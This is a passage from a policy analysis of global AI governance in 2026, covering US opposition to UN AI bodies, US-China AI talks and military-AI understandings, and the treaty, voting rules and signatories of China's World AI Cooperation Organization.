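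### The American case against UN governance

The United States stated its objections well before the February vote. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". President Donald Trump was slightly more favorable the same week. He proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

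In February 2026 the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace gave the fullest version of the US objection, saying that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies open to influence by "authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies", the Associated Press reported. Lovelace also complained that the Panel's selection was not transparent and said that Washington would work with like-minded countries instead. In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*).

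Much of the American criticism is aimed at powers the UN does not have. The American delegate accused the UN of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology, which neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can do. The criticism is stronger as a warning about what such bodies might lead to, because a panel's findings can become the basis for later rules, and a country with most of the world's AI computing power has the most to lose from those rules. The worry about authoritarian influence also has some basis, since China began pressing its priorities on the Panel the day the Assembly appointed it. But American objections have not stopped either body, and a government that takes little part in them leaves more of the agenda to China.

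### What China and the United States have agreed

The United States was negotiating with China while attacking global governance in New York. Officials from the two countries had held one round of talks on AI risk under President Joe Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point, though Trump and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

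Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI. That is true only if the 2024 talks do not count. Xi's state visit to Washington days later produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident".

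The two governments described the deal in different words. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, calls it artificial intelligence throughout its report, *Urgent* (2026). Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said that AI must always remain under human control.

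So far, China has handled the most urgent questions about advanced AI with one other country. Jia's remarks in Geneva focused on access and choice, and China's request to the Panel was about capacity-building. Chinese specialists have suggested a much harder agenda for the bilateral talks. One proposal covered by the newsletter AI Safety in China includes terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange safety-incident reports and methods for evaluating models.

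There is a practical reason for this, and it doesn't necessarily mean that China thinks the UN is unsuitable. The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power that the Panel counted, and an alert about a dangerous model is most useful to a government that can act on it. The United States will also discuss such matters with China, but not through the UN. Kratsios said after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China might prefer a UN channel if it could get one, but it doesn't appear to have asked for one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did ask. He told the Security Council in September that governments should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them and a global alert system.

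The bilateral channel also excludes every other country, including any in Africa or Latin America that suffers an AI incident. Yet equal participation is the main reason China gives for preferring the UN.

### Military AI

China's position on military AI can show whether it wants international rules that would limit its own power. The Panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian uses of AI. Governments have separately discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Those talks require consensus, so China, Russia or the United States can each block an agreement.

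China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In a working paper of 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and gave them five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **No way to stop it:** nobody can end the attack once it has begun.
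- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Together, these describe a weapon that hardly any army would want, because nobody could switch it off and it might attack its own side's troops. The ban would not cover a drone that chooses and kills its own targets, as long as an operator could recall it. China could therefore sign a treaty on these terms and give up almost nothing it is likely to build.

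China was also cautious in December 2023, when it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia and India among those against. It imposed no limits and mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views. In September 2024, China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul, held outside the UN, but did not endorse the voluntary guidelines that about 60 countries accepted.

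China has gone further with American presidents. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

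Bessent's wording is open to interpretation. At one point he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another he said only that no major operation should begin without human involvement. An officer could comply with the weaker version by ordering an attack and then letting a swarm of drones choose whom to kill. China's definition would also allow this, as long as someone could recall the drones.

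## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

China is also setting up an AI organization outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It has a founding agreement, a host city and, by the Foreign Ministry's count, 38 founding members. In early November 2026 it did not yet legally exist, because the agreement needs three ratifications and China's was the first. The agreement commits WAICO to working with the UN process on AI. Observers disagree about whether WAICO will strengthen that process or draw countries away from it, and the organization has no record yet to judge by.

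### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described it as part of an effort to make AI development and governance more open and equitable. Xi took the idea to the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea, which he attended on 1 November, according to Fudan University. The United States skipped that meeting, as Tanner and colleagues note, so Xi could present China as the champion of cooperation on AI with no American rival present.

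No other government had formally announced that it would join before the signing ceremony, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

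Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). Guo did not name the 38th member. He said that China would now work to get the organization running, focusing on capacity-building for the Global South.

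The term "founding member" overstates the countries' status at this stage. A signatory becomes a party, bound by the agreement, only once it has ratified and the agreement is in force. When Guo spoke, the other 37 had shown interest but had not committed to paying dues.

### What the agreement provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the main articles in August 2026.

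| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes: AI that serves people and is available to all; international cooperation; a narrower gap between countries in access to AI; joint responses to its risks |
| 3 | Civilian AI only; six functions |
| 5 and 6 | A Council of members, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| 7 | A quorum of two-thirds; consensus where possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote |
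| 9 | Annual dues from members, plus approved donations and income from projects |
| 10 | Membership open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| 15 | Entry into force after three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal on at least one year's notice |

Article 3 excludes military AI, as do the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The first of WAICO's six functions is to provide a platform that matches supply with demand among members. A health ministry that wants software for reading X-rays, for example, might use it to find a supplier. WAICO would also support capacity-building, joint research and open-source development, and coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. It would promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" and cooperate with other international organizations.

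China stands to gain most from the matching platform. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* points out that most of the other members have limited technology of their own. Chinese companies would therefore probably be the suppliers in most matches. The work on standards could reinforce this, since a country that aligns its technical rules with China's will find Chinese products easier to buy. SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards for a European audience, leaves open whether WAICO will produce "genuine pluralism" or the adoption of China-led standards.

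None of the six functions includes inspecting companies or punishing a member that ignores a decision. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce binding principles and guidelines without another treaty. That would go well beyond "align" and "coordinate", the verbs in Article 3, and would require members to accept duties on AI that few governments have accepted.

WAICO's Council will set each country's dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. One advantage is that the classes already exist, so the new organization does not have to negotiate which countries count as poor.

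WAICO can also accept voluntary contributions from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and donors may not use them to distort the organization's purposes. With the Council's approval, a Chinese cloud company could pay for a training programme. The agreement does not set the size of the budget, and if dues are low, contributions from China and its companies could fund most of the work.

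### How the Council would vote

The Council must first seek consensus. If it fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend for the meeting to count. Assuming one vote each and no abstentions, the numbers work out as follows:

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
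|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that any 13 of 29 members could pass a decision, as could one member in an organization of three. But with 20 of the 29 at the meeting, two-thirds is 13.33, so 13 votes are not enough. They would be enough if one of the 20 abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes, because two-thirds of 19 is 12.67. Likewise, with two of three members at the meeting, both would have to vote in favour unless one abstained.

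The underlying concern remains after the correction, because a minority of members (14 of 29, or 18 of 38) could decide for everyone at a thinly attended meeting. China could also lose a vote, since it has no veto as it does in the UN Security Council, and any 13 members could block a Chinese proposal at a full meeting of 38. This rule is looser than the consensus that China asked for in its 2023 Initiative. However, a country that relies on China for its training and computing power may hesitate to vote against it under any voting rule.

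The low threshold for entry into force matters most at the start. Two more ratifications would establish WAICO with three members, and any two of them could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues. Magliveras worries that it would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. A more likely problem is that China and one close partner would settle the practical details before Brazil or South Africa had finished ratifying. Later members would need a two-thirds vote to change those rules.

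### Who signed and who did not

SESEC lists the first 37 signatories by region, counting Russia as part of Asia:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
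| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, or 34 percent, compared with 28 percent of the UN's members. The summary of the July 2026 dialogue at Brookings includes an incorrect remark that few African countries had signed.

Basu's judgement that developing countries had not explicitly backed China's AI diplomacy is also out of date. It was fair when the Carnegie Endowment published it in May 2026, two months before any country signed on to the Chinese-led organization. Dozens of developing countries have since signed, though none of them had ratified by early November.

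China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building had 143 co-sponsors, nearly four times the 37 countries that have signed up to WAICO so far. Nigeria and Egypt were among the first to sponsor the resolution, but neither is among the 37. Co-sponsoring a resolution costs nothing, whereas WAICO members pay annual dues and belong to an organization that the US government dislikes.

India's absence does the most damage to WAICO's claim to speak for the Global South. India has more people than any other country, belongs to BRICS with China, and hosted its own AI summit in February 2026. Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on the list either. No member of the EU or the G7 signed. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population, but China accounts for a large part of both.

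The group includes authoritarian governments such as Russia, Belarus, Iran, Myanmar and Cuba, but also Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Senegal and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. Some of the signatories also work closely with the West. France invited Brazil and Kenya to take part in the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, a month before both signed in Shanghai.

### Pax Silica

The United States has its own group with a different purpose. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, brought in ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Chile, Panama and Kazakhstan, for a total of 24.

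Countries join Pax Silica by signing a non-binding declaration, so on paper they commit to less than they would by joining WAICO. Pax Silica also has funding. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each, to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. A pilot will start with Panama's ports and customs. This is useful to countries that make, mine or ship goods in the supply chain, but it offers little to countries like Lesotho that mainly want trained officials and access to computers, which are the countries WAICO is aimed at.

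Kazakhstan signed up to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica within three weeks, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* nonetheless portrays AI governance as a choice between a Chinese-led path built on WAICO and an American-led one centred on export controls. Kazakhstan's two memberships are compatible as long as Pax Silica concerns supply chains and WAICO concerns training and applications. They would conflict if Washington applied to Pax Silica the ban on duplicative memberships that it reportedly considered in August.

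### Does WAICO support the UN or compete with it?

China says that WAICO supports the UN. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) backs a central role for the UN in global governance, endorses the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and warns about the "fragmentation of global AI governance". It also announces WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organization on AI. Another body adds to that fragmentation, but China can reply that the agreement requires WAICO to promote convergence with the UN's work. SESEC lists support for the UN among WAICO's three priorities, including help in carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

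Guterres gave this account some credibility by attending the ceremony and calling WAICO the "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, because a Secretary-General has more reason than most people to object to a rival to the UN. But he also has reason to stay on good terms with China, one of the UN's largest funders, and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

WAICO is an independent organization outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, whereas the 2023 Initiative had referred to discussing an institution within the UN framework. The Universal Postal Union, whose scale of dues WAICO borrows, is also a separate organization with its own members and budget, but a formal agreement with the UN makes it a specialized agency. WAICO could seek a similar agreement, but none of the articles that Magliveras describes requires it to, so the promised convergence depends on what the Council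 decides.

Basu expects China to use WAICO to line up countries' positions before votes at the UN. Article 3 would allow this, since it lists building "policy consensus" as one of the functions. The gain in votes would be modest, because 38 countries are under a fifth of the General Assembly, and China already works with the far larger Group of 77. A permanent staff in Shanghai might matter more, because it could draft proposals for members to take to New York, and small delegations often welcome a ready-made text. This would increase China's influence but would hardly undermine the UN, where the EU's members also agree on positions in advance.

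The UN's AI initiatives cannot produce binding law, and governments are not discussing an AI treaty there. Magliveras sees this as an opening for WAICO, and argues that if it managed to write binding rules, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Global Dialogue. But WAICO is poorly placed to write such rules. Rules for advanced AI would need to cover the American companies that build much of it, and the United States has not joined. WAICO might write rules for how its members buy and use AI, which would be of some use to them but would not amount to global regulation.

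Researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, see WAICO as a competitor, though mainly to Western bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI agreements and institutions a month before the signing. They scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. They rated each of the five 0, 0.5 or 1, so scores could range from −2 to +3.

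WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. The Global Partnership on AI, whose members commit to shared democratic values, scored −1. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organization both opens membership to every state, without a test of values, and puts development first. They call the result "competitive regime creation", a political science term for dissatisfied states building new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones.

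The scores are less decisive than they look. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all states and scored +1, so WAICO's position looks unique only if +1 counts as the middle. Guey and colleagues also had to score WAICO from early statements, while several of the other texts were finished legal documents. The signed agreement lists safe and trustworthy AI among its purposes. Still, the comparison indicates that WAICO is likelier to rival the Western groups than the UN, because its open membership and focus on development set it further apart from them. The UN already admits all states, and most of its member governments share that focus.

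Participants in the Brookings dialogue were more dismissive and saw WAICO as mostly display. They had a good case in July, when the organization had no budget, leader or programme, and Xi announced new training places and AI centres the day after the signing as China's own commitments. Ratification within four months suggests that Beijing wants more than a ceremony, although ratification is easy for a government whose legislature does not refuse it.

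WAICO is most likely to compete with the UN in providing practical help. UN members declined to create a global fund for AI in 2024, so the UN has little to offer a government that needs computers or trained staff. If China pays for these through WAICO, developing countries will benefit, and their ministers will have more reason to attend meetings in Shanghai than in New York. They could also favor WAICO because its Council is to meet every year, while the Global Dialogue has no mandate beyond its session in May 2027. How hard China works to extend the Dialogue will be early evidence of whether it wants WAICO to supplement the UN's work or replace it.
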